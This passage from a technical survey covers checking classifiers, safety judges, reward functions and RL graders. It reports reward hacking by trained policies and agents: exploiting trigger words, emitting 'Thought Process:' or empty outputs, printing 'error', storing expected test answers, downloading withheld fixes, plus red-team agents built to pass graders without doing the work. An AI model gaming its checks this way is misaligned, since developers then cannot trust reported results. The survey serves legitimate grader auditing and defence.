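| Swearing that targets nobody | A complaint about having to be somewhere | 98.0% |
| Praise for a group | "I love [group]." | 54.0% |
| Hate quoted in order to denounce it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| Hateful statement negated | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |

Perspective caught 90% of the hateful cases but passed only 48% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 77% averages good results on swearing with almost complete failure on negation. Another commercial classifier, SiftNinja, passed 87% of the harmless cases but caught only 9% of the hateful ones, so it would have scored well on a suite made up only of harmless near-misses.

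Passing a functional test shows only that the classifier lacks one weakness. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using the suite to supplement real examples of hate speech. They also chose the proportion of hateful cases in the suite, 69%, so its results don't measure precision in real traffic.

XSTest applies a similar idea to requests sent to chatbots. It includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% on XSTest for its own classifier.

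#### A 2026 successor to HateCheck

Recent language models do much better on HateCheck. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four and found balanced accuracies of 95% to 97%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones.) The individual tests still revealed weaknesses. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 statements that quote hate to denounce it, compared with 146 for Perspective.

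For a stricter comparison, Wang and Song then took the suite's 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups and compared each model's missed-harm rate for one group with its average for the other six. Only the name of the group changes, so any consistent difference must come from how the model treats that group. Hy4 Preview's missed-harm rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. When Hy4 missed a hateful sentence about women, its explanation often described the sentence as personal dislike, while it labeled the same sentence about another group as hate speech.

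Using identical sentences for every group also prevents a misleading comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% on harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 false alarms for Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. On templates shared by all the groups, the excess was 3.6 points.

Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech did not solve the problem. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigration status, although HateCheck labels hate against immigrants as hateful. With the definition in its prompt, Hy4 missed 13 such cases that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Those errors come partly from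 a mismatch between the written policy and the labels, which a tester should look for before blaming the classifier.

### Safety judges on unfamiliar outputs

HateCheck's cases are single, clear sentences. Safety researchers also use classifiers on long chatbot replies to prompts meant to elicit harmful help. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model judge labels the reply harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examines how much people agree with these judges.

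The study tested four open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It sent the requests both unchanged and through several automated attacks. A judge called StrongREJECT scored all the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had classified as harmful. They rated each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful, even if the information was wrong.

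Of the replies StrongREJECT flagged, people judged 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so about four in five flags were false alarms. The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.

The study then ran four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, chosen so that half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful. On average, the judges were right less than 60% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. When the requests were unchanged, HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

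A different threshold would not have helped much. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the study calculated the chance that a judge called JailJudge gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one. It was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, while random scoring would give 50%.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

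#### How much the study shows

The same judges can do far better on other data. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on 100 examples from a set that researchers commonly use to compare judges. Llama Guard 3 was 92% accurate, and HarmBench's judge was 83% accurate.

Much of the gap probably comes from how *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected its replies. People labelled only those that StrongREJECT had already called harmful, to avoid spending time on thousands of obvious refusals. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless reply in the sample, and similar judges were likely to make the same mistakes. The near-chance accuracy applies to this hard subset, and accuracy over all replies could be much higher. For example, if 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are plain refusals that a judge always labels harmless, and the judge classifies 55 of the other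 100 correctly, its overall accuracy is 95.5%.

The selection also leaves out any harmful reply that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't estimate how much harm the judges miss in general. Some of the disagreement may reflect different policies. A judge that checks for dangerous information could reasonably pass a reply that goes along with a harmful request but gets everything wrong, whereas the human labellers would have called it harmful.

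The hard subset still matters, because an attack success rate counts only flagged replies. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many replies, which lets false alarms accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies, if its errors are independent. One study multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, and the attack with the highest reported rate then had the lowest. Anyone reporting such a rate should have people label a sample of the flagged replies from each model and attack.

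### Changes of style

Eiras and colleagues tested whether style alone can change a judge's verdict. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, as a news report and as a story. A person who had not seen the original labels then labelled the new versions. The new labels matched the old ones for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports, so a reliable judge's verdicts should hardly have changed.

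| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The largest change was in HarmBench's judge, which missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories. Three of the four judges became more lenient towards stories, and Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Bullet lists made little difference. With only 50 replies of each kind, the smaller changes amount to a few verdicts and could be due to chance.

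This is the same kind of test as rewriting a correct maths answer, and a tester can repeat it with the styles expected in the classifier's input. It measures only sensitivity to innocent changes. When Eiras and colleagues tried to deceive the judges, some missed every harmful reply, so a classifier that people have a reason to evade also needs a search for counterexamples.

### Differences between kinds of harm

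LLM judges agree more about some kinds of harm than others. For a Canadian AI Safety Institute study, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of requests. One group asked for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as credit scores, visas and hiring. The other involved overt harm, such as violence and crime.

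Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, correcting for chance as kappa does but allowing more than two raters. On whether an English reply was safe, the judges' alpha was 0.60 for overt harm and −0.04 for regulated advice, which is no better than chance. Much of the disagreement about advice seems to have been about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges labeled most of them safe.

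The judges' verdicts could also depend on the language. In one case, a reply gave someone a likely credit score without a warning that it was only an estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the English version safe but called the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning.

The comparison makes judges look better at handling overt harm than they generally are, because GPT-4o-mini refused most of the overtly harmful requests and refusals are easy to recognise as safe. The study also had no human labels, so it measured the judges' consistency rather than their accuracy.

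Hu's comparison, which did have labels, shows that a classifier can miss much of the harm outside its own policy. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four kinds of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items across six benchmarks, including most of those in BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds. An overall missed-harm rate therefore depends heavily on which harms are in the exemplar set. The tester should include every kind of harm in the policy and report the missed-harm rate for each one.

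## Checking reward functions before training

A safety classifier returns a verdict, but many reward functions return a number, such as points for each kilometre a self-driving car covers. A tester can rarely say what the number should be, but can much more easily say which of two examples is better. The basic check is therefore whether the better example scores higher.

### Ordering tests

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Their examples were a journey in which the car arrives, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it crashes halfway. Almost everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst.

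Suppose the destination is 40 km away, and an invented reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 10 points for a crash.

| Journey | Points for distance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 20 | −10 | 10 |

This reward function gives a higher score to a drive that is certain to end in a crash than to standing still. Knox and colleagues could estimate the scores for nine published reward functions, and seven had the same fault.

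A penalty of 30 would correct the order, since the crash would then score −10. But the reward function would still tolerate very dangerous driving, because training maximises the average score over many journeys. If one journey in five arrives and the rest crash halfway, the average is

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × (−10) = 0

This equals the score for staying parked, so the reward function favours driving for any car that covers more than 30 km per crash.

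Knox and colleagues call this break-even rate an indifference point, and a tester can compare it with the risk that people would accept. By a rough estimate from accident statistics, even the strictest of the nine published reward functions scored driving above not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. This standard is unfair to one of the nine, which was for a racing video game.

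If the crash penalty is heavy, a policy that can't yet drive may learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training.

The examples should include ways of scoring well without doing the job. When a reward function gives points for progress, a common loophole is driving in circles to collect the same points repeatedly. A tester can check for this by scoring the same journey with and without the circling. If the version with circling scores higher, the reward function has the loophole.

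Rewards for how the car drives, rather than for what the drive achieves, also need this test. At least 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed used such rewards, for example to encourage the car to stay in the centre of its lane. A useful pair of examples would be a car that leaves the centre to avoid a pedestrian and one that stays in it.

### Reward models and training results

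Developers also train reward models, which are language models that score responses after learning from examples of better and worse ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them on 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right one the highest score. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. The best reward model averaged 84.1%, but got only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

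Some prompts have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. For these, the benchmark checks that every right answer scores above every wrong one, and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. If the gaps among the right answers were larger, training might push the policy towards one particular colour more strongly than towards being correct.

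Reward models with higher accuracy on the benchmark also tended to be better at picking the best of several responses. When 113 reward models each chose from 16 responses by a fixed language model, the quality of their picks had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

The benchmark score was a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results, raising the policy's average on nine other benchmarks from 54.1 to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, and these came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of training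 with them.

When a reward model picks from 16 responses, they all come from a model that doesn't change, whereas training keeps changing the outputs. Low accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy is not enough to accept one. The training results may also make the reward models look better than they are, because Malik and colleagues reported the best point in each run, which hides any later decline.

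### How J affects learning from pass-or-fail rewards

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, correct outputs earn an average reward equal to the grader's sensitivity, and wrong outputs earn an average of 1 − specificity. The difference between the two averages is J.

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts at the same task. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore changes nothing, and only the difference in reward between right and wrong outputs, J, matters. GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so a right output's advantage over a wrong one is J/σ.

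From this, Rad and colleagues derive how the share of wrong outputs, w, changes during training if the grader's errors are random:

rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · w² · (1 − w)²

η sets the size of the training steps. w falls towards 0 if J is positive, rises towards 1 if J is negative, and has no tendency to move either way if J is 0. A smaller positive J slows learning but leads to the same final accuracy, given enough time. The formula also shows that even a perfect grader can't teach anything to a policy that never produces a right output (w = 1).

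A policy can still learn at different speeds from two graders with the same J, because σ depends on the kind of error. The table compares the lenient grader described earlier (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.82) with the strict one (sensitivity 0.82, specificity 0.98) when only 10% of a policy's attempts are right.

| Grader | J | Share of attempts accepted | σ | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
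| Strict | 0.80 | 10% | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Lenient | 0.80 | 26% | 0.44 | 1.8 |

The lenient grader gives the weaker signal because most of the attempts it accepts are wrong. When the policy gets 90% of attempts right, the strict grader gives the weaker signal instead. False accepts should therefore do more harm than false rejects on hard tasks.

Experiments fit this, although the difference is small. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached a pass rate of 20.8% with correct rewards. With a J of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts. Both runs ended below the one with correct rewards because training stopped after a fixed time.

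Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of questions (J = 0.2) still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed (J = 0.4). A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, even when the errors are random.

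The formula can fail completely if the policy can learn to trigger an error in the grader. Suppose a grader is perfect except that it accepts any output containing the word "python", and 1% of wrong outputs contain it. Its J is 0.99. Among outputs that contain the word, the grader accepts right and wrong ones alike, so its J there is 0. If training makes the word more common, the overall J falls towards 0, and a J measured on outputs from before training would not reflect the drop.

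### Errors that a policy learns to exploit

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with errors of this kind by adding both to a grader for arithmetic problems. The table shows how many new problems each policy solved after training.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
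| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by only about 3 points. Training with a grader that accepted every output containing the word "python" left the model's accuracy at 0.6% instead of 85.6%, far lower than before training.

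The two words had different effects because of what the policy wrote along with them. Outputs that began with "Certainly" mostly went on to solve the problem properly. Once every output contained the word, they all earned full reward, so training had nothing left to improve and accuracy plateaued. Outputs with "python" ended in a made-up number.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues looked at how often the untrained policy used a phrase and whether the outputs containing it were more or less accurate than average. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, using a grader that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the results show the pattern.

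| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Accuracy of those outputs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Above average | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Above average | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Below average | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Below average | 89% |

Phrases that accompanied good work led to a plateau, while a common phrase that accompanied bad work made the policy collapse into repeating its instructions without ever answering. A rarer phrase that accompanied bad work did almost no harm, because honest solutions earned reward more reliably and the phrase disappeared.

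A policy can also fail to exploit an error that looks serious. One model never wrote "python" in training, so it learned normally. When the grader only half the time accepted outputs containing "python", the Qwen and OLMo models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with a correct grader. This is probably because honest attempts soon succeeded more than half the time and became the better choice.

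A tester can make the same two measurements before training, but only for triggers they already know about. The initial false-accept rate is a poor substitute for these measurements. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted by limiting it to one side of the right answer. The final accuracy got worse, probably because the errors now all pushed the policy in the same direction.

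False rejects can also lead to strange behaviour. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model instead added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models still learned arithmetic, though more slowly, but their answers would not suit a developer who wanted plain English.

### Errors in a real test suite

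Planted errors show what can happen, but they may be easier to exploit than those in ordinary graders. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang studied the false accepts of an existing test suite and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

The experiment used 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Half of the training runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other half instead used about 105 extra tests per task from the EvalPlus project. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model.

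After 400 training steps, the models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the weak tests, on tasks neither group had trained on. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set in advance. However, the weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the models.

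In these runs, the weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all of them and found that 47.6% were truly wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a fault in the extra tests or an input the task didn't allow. An earlier version of this analysis put the share of wrong programs at 69%.

#### An audit before training

Zhang also tested a way to predict, with little compute, where the false accepts would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task. For each task, Zhang recorded what share of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones.

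This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two shares ranked the tasks in the same order. On tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks removes about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

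The audit works less well on tasks that the untrained model rarely solves. In three cases across the main experiment and two repetitions with other models, a task had a clean audit but more than half of its rewarded programs later failed the extra tests. For each of these tasks, at most 4 of the 16 audit programs had passed the weak tests, which is too few to rule out a high error rate.

#### Why the results differ

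The two experiments probably had different results because only one gave the policy an error it could find and repeat. The word "python" worked on every arithmetic problem, so each success made the policy more likely to use it on the others. The trick also earned full reward every time, while honest attempts at first succeeded only about a fifth of the time.

The weak Python tests accepted different wrong programs for different tasks, so a mistake that earned reward on one task was unlikely to help on the next. The policy also doesn't seem to have learned new mistakes. Zhang compared wrongly accepted programs from the untrained models and the trained policy, and 9 of 11 common kinds of wrong output were at least as frequent in the untrained models' programs. The 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs were all different, whereas a policy that had discovered a trick would probably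 have repeated it.

Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer training. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the longest runs lasted 800 steps. A more capable model might notice that certain kinds of input are never tested and exploit this on many tasks at once. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of plateaus and collapse in a model with 32 billion parameters, but that experiment also used planted errors on arithmetic.

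Better tests can make more difference than they did in Zhang's study. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on competition problems, many of which had five tests or fewer. Adding automatically written tests improved results on three coding benchmarks by 3–5%. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger gain.

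### Whether a check stays valid during training

A check before training is useful only if the grader still works on the outputs the policy produces later, and there is good evidence that some graders don't.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. The judges caught the mistakes of weak models more easily than those of strong ones. The fall in one judge's specificity from 0.68 to 0.17 that Gupta and Joshi report comes from this study. J can't be higher than specificity, so the judge's J on the strongest models' solutions was at most 0.17.

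These figures compare different models, not one policy at different stages of training. But Gupta and Joshi also describe a training run in which a weak model judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

#### Collapse under model judges

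Policies have also found outputs that a model judge accepts whatever the question. Gupta and Joshi report two cases:

- **A stock opening.** One judge tended to accept responses that began as if they were about to reason through the problem. In the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".
- **Empty outputs.** Another judge gave a simple yes or no on maths answers. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing, a habit that was fixed within about 170 steps.

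A no-op check would have caught the second fault if the judge had accepted the particular empty output the tester tried. Finding the first fault required a search for counterexamples, because nobody would have thought to include those two words in an ordinary set of examples.

Repairing the second judge by training it further on phrases that had fooled it cut the average number of false accepts per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. But a new search found other phrases that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, and a policy might find them too in a longer run.

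#### The Avalon-M1 audit

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of graders failing during a large training run. The researchers trained teams of agents, all copies of a model with 120 billion parameters, in 147 environments. An environment is a set of tasks and the software and graders those tasks need.

The team had audited the environments before training, but they still made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments during the run. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 recent attempts for signs of trouble, such as commands that read the grader's files or many attempts with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the three best attempts in each environment to see how each had earned its score.

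The most common grading fault, in 60 environments, was that feedback or error messages revealed answers or the names of hidden tests. Other environments rewarded work that avoided the task. The table gives three examples.

| Task | Shortcut | Score with the shortcut | Best honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a graphics driver | Report that every program fails to compile | 0.71–0.76, mostly from the shortcut | 0.37 |
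| Write an interpreter for WebAssembly programs | Print "error" for every program | 28.7 | About 38 |
| Write a C compiler | Store the expected results of the public test programs | 1,247 | 289 |

The first two shortcuts worked because the expected result of so many tests was a failure, including 93% of the visible compilation tests for the graphics driver. Running an agent that always gives the same answer would have revealed both faults before training. Zarov and colleagues recommend scoring several such trivial agents, all of which should get about zero.

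One scoring rule passed that test but was still faulty. In a task about checking cryptographic data, the score was the share of valid items accepted multiplied by the share of invalid items rejected. Accepting everything earned 1 × 0 = 0, but deciding by coin toss earned 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 out of 1. A coin toss has a J of 0, so Zarov and colleagues adopted J as the score for tasks of this kind.

Fixing one fault often led the policy to exploit another. In one set of coding tasks, agents could find the original fix in the project's stored history. After the team removed it, 24 of 66 attempts downloaded the fix or the project's code from the internet instead. Those attempts averaged 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05. The compiler task already guarded against stored results by renaming variables and changing the spacing in the test programs, but the agents' program ignored names and spacing, so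 it recognised all 518 altered programs.

Many of the 305 fixes dealt with crashes, time limits and agents interfering with one another's files rather than grading errors. Most of the faults had probably been there from the start, so the number shows how much the earlier audits had missed, not how fast the graders got worse. There was no comparison run without the fixes, so nobody knows how much they improved the final model.

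### What to recheck, on whose outputs, and when

The outputs to check are the current policy's, because they determine what it learns next. Old examples are still useful for testing a fix, but they can't reveal a trick the policy has only just learned.

Exploitation can begin early or late. In the arithmetic experiments, false accepts of near misses took over within about 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that planted eight biases in model judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Checking only at the start and end of a run could therefore waste most of the training. The following schedule is based on these cases.

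| When | Which outputs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Several per task from the untrained policy | Tasks with many false accepts, and known triggers that the policy already uses |
| Every 25 steps or so at first, then less often | A random sample of accepted outputs and another of rejected ones | The share of each that is really right |
| At the same times | The highest-scoring outputs, and any large group with the same score | How they earned the score |
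| After each repair | Earlier exemplars and recent outputs, both right and wrong | New false rejects, and new ways around the repair |
| At the end | A random sample from the final policy | Sensitivity, specificity and true accuracy |

Correctness labels have to come from something other than the grader, such as stricter tests, a better but slower judge, or a person. If the reward rises while a smaller share of the accepted outputs is correct, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the grader.

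The regular samples can be small, because a trick that earns reward soon becomes common. If a tenth of accepted outputs use it, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong takes a sample of about 300 with no errors, by the rule of three. A trick that works in only one environment can easily be missing from a sample of the whole run, so each environment needs its own sample. Zarov and colleagues covered 147 environments by having programs search the attempts first, then confirming each finding in the original records.

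If a correct grader exists but takes too many resources to use at every training step, a developer could use it for some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this on the arithmetic problems. Using the correct grader once every 10 steps was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger while also learning to solve the problem, so the faulty grader still accepted everything.

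Repairs made during a run can also introduce false rejects. Some of the new checks in Zarov and colleagues' environments blocked honest work, which the policy would then have learned to avoid. So they first measured how often a new check fired on real attempts. They also made the check test each submission independently, so that one mistaken block would not fail everything the agent did afterwards.

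If a reward function returns a number, the tester can build new ordering tests by taking the highest-scoring of the policy's latest outputs and pairing each with a plain, correct solution to the same task. If the plain solution is better but scores lower, the function is rewarding the wrong thing, even if it still ranks all the original exemplars correctly.

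## The checks compared on the same graders

A grader can do well on one of the four checks and badly on another. In an invented example, a program must print the median of a list of sensor readings, ignoring any −1, which marks a missing reading. The median is the middle number after sorting, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length.

The grader runs each submission on three lists, [3, 1, 2], [5] and [1, 2, 3], and compares the printed text, character by character, with "2", "5" and "2". The reference solution sorts the list and prints the median, but mistakenly includes the −1s.

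The reference prints the expected text and passes. An empty program prints nothing and fails. Both results are what a tester would hope for.

The tester then plants two faults in the reference. A mutant that skips the sorting prints 1 for the list 3, 1, 2, so the tests catch it. A mutant that prints the lower of the two middle numbers when a list has an even length survives, because all three test lists have an odd length. It is not equivalent to the reference, because it prints 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where the reference prints 2.5.

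An attacker who has read the tests submits a program that prints 5 for any list with one item and 2 for any other list. It passes without calculating anything. Ordinary mutation rules would not generate such a program.

Finally, the tester asks someone to label a sample of real submissions. One submission handles every list correctly but fails because it prints "2.0". The labeller also reads the task description and notices that the reference counts −1 as a reading. For the readings 4, −1, 6, the reference prints 4, but the right answer is 5.

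Mutation testing and search can't reveal the −1 fault if the tester takes the reference's behaviour as the truth. They can even make the grader worse. If the tester adds the list 4, −1, 6 to the tests and copies the expected answer from the reference, the new test requires 4, so the grader now rejects every correct program.

The table shows whether each check would reveal these faults, along with one that the median grader doesn't have.

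| Fault | Reference and empty program | Mutation testing | Search for counterexamples | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing library makes every program fail | Yes | No, every mutant looks caught | No, every attack fails | Yes, but with more work |
| No test has an even-length list | No | Yes | Probably | If a submission gets such lists wrong |
| Stored answers pass | No | No | Yes | If someone submits such a program |
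| The grader rejects "2.0" | No | No | No | Yes |
| The reference counts −1 as a reading | No | No | Not if the reference decides what is wrong | If the labeller works from the task description |

The missing library is a good reason to run the reference first, because a grader that rejects everything has a perfect mutation score and resists every attack. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for hardware-design code, therefore makes mutants of a design only after the unmodified reference passes the benchmark's own tests. In some of those benchmarks, the reference has a different name from the one the tests look for. If nobody corrected the name, every mutant would fail for that reason and count as caught.

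### Doing nothing and doing almost everything

Real graders show the same differences. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. It ran a do-nothing agent on them, and made near misses from each reference solution by leaving out one step or slightly changing one value.

An agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 tasks. On another 33, the graders rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near miss each, and about half of the near misses overall. The no-op check alone would have missed the faults in all 33 of these graders.

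A grader needs only one working test to reject an agent that does nothing, but it needs tests that cover every required step to reject every near miss.

### Attacks and corrupted outputs on science tasks

Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of 70 research tasks, such as reconstructing an image or fitting a model to data. According to Terminal-Bench, scientists and others proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers checked the science and the grading before accepting these 70. Most of the graders examine files the agent leaves behind.

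Rajan tested these graders in two ways. One was an attack, in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an hour per task to pass without doing the work. The agent could not read the tests. It had to work out how the grader probably behaved, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It passed none of the 61 tasks on which it finished.

For the mutation test, Rajan took the reference's output files for 40 tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways. Some mutants had every number scaled up, others had shuffled rows, and others had numbers replaced by NaN ("not a number"). Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. The attacking agent had finished its attempts at four of those five tasks and passed none of them.

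The difference arises because mutation testing starts from a correct output and an agent does not. One of the five graders accepts a reconstructed map with every value multiplied by 1.34. To exploit this, an agent would first need a map with the right pattern, which is most of the work. Another grader checks only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it accepts a table in which NaN replaces the locations of the best solutions. An agent would still have to find the lowest value to exploit that.

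These gaps would not help a cheat much, but they matter for honest attempts. For example, a method that finds the right pattern would pass the map task even if it got the scale badly wrong.

Attacks can also find faults that corrupted outputs miss. In a separate set of short attacks, Sonnet 5.5 could read the tests, and it got past 1 of 67 graders. That grader's task was to decode text stored as DNA, and the grader made its hidden text with a random-number generator that always started from the same seed. The attacker's program ran the generator again instead of decoding anything. Its output was correct, so no corruption of the output would have exposed the fault.

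In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues altered the reference results for 39 of the science tasks by corrupting output files or cutting the reference script short. The graders accepted 46 of 146 altered results. A check by hand found that only 5 of these, from 3 tasks, broke a requirement of the task. Another 18 had the same effect as the original, often because the cut had removed only a printed message. Counting every accepted alteration as a false accept would have given about nine times the actual number. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders accepted 44 altered results, of which 10 were wrong.

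### SWE-bench Pro V2 after its repair

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of the coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. On all 642 remaining tasks, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails.

The engineers also ran a strong check for false rejects. After one engineer corrected a task description, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, wrote a solution from the corrected description. The correction went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the tests.

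Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the 642 tasks, trying each task once without seeing the tests and once with them in view. On 23 tasks, the grader accepted a wrong patch, one that failed a further test the reference passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments tested. The true number may be higher, because on 35 other tasks the grader accepted patches that Rajan could not show to be right or wrong.

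The repair left these gaps because it mostly addressed the opposite error. Of the 391 repaired tasks, 119 had tests with requirements missing from the description, and 228 had faults in the grading setup or environment. Only one repair strengthened a weak test. The engineers' policy was not to write new tests, so they usually discarded tasks whose tests checked too little, 33 in all.

The audits that chose tasks for review had the same bias. In one, a model read the failed runs of four agent setups and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. Because it read only failed runs, it could not find wrong patches that passed. Another model looked for behaviour that no test covered, but it only compared the texts, without running anything.

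The repair did work for false rejects. One task was to list installed Mac applications. Its tests expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the description returned "Sample.app". None of the four agent setups had solved the task. After an engineer added the missing rule to the description, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

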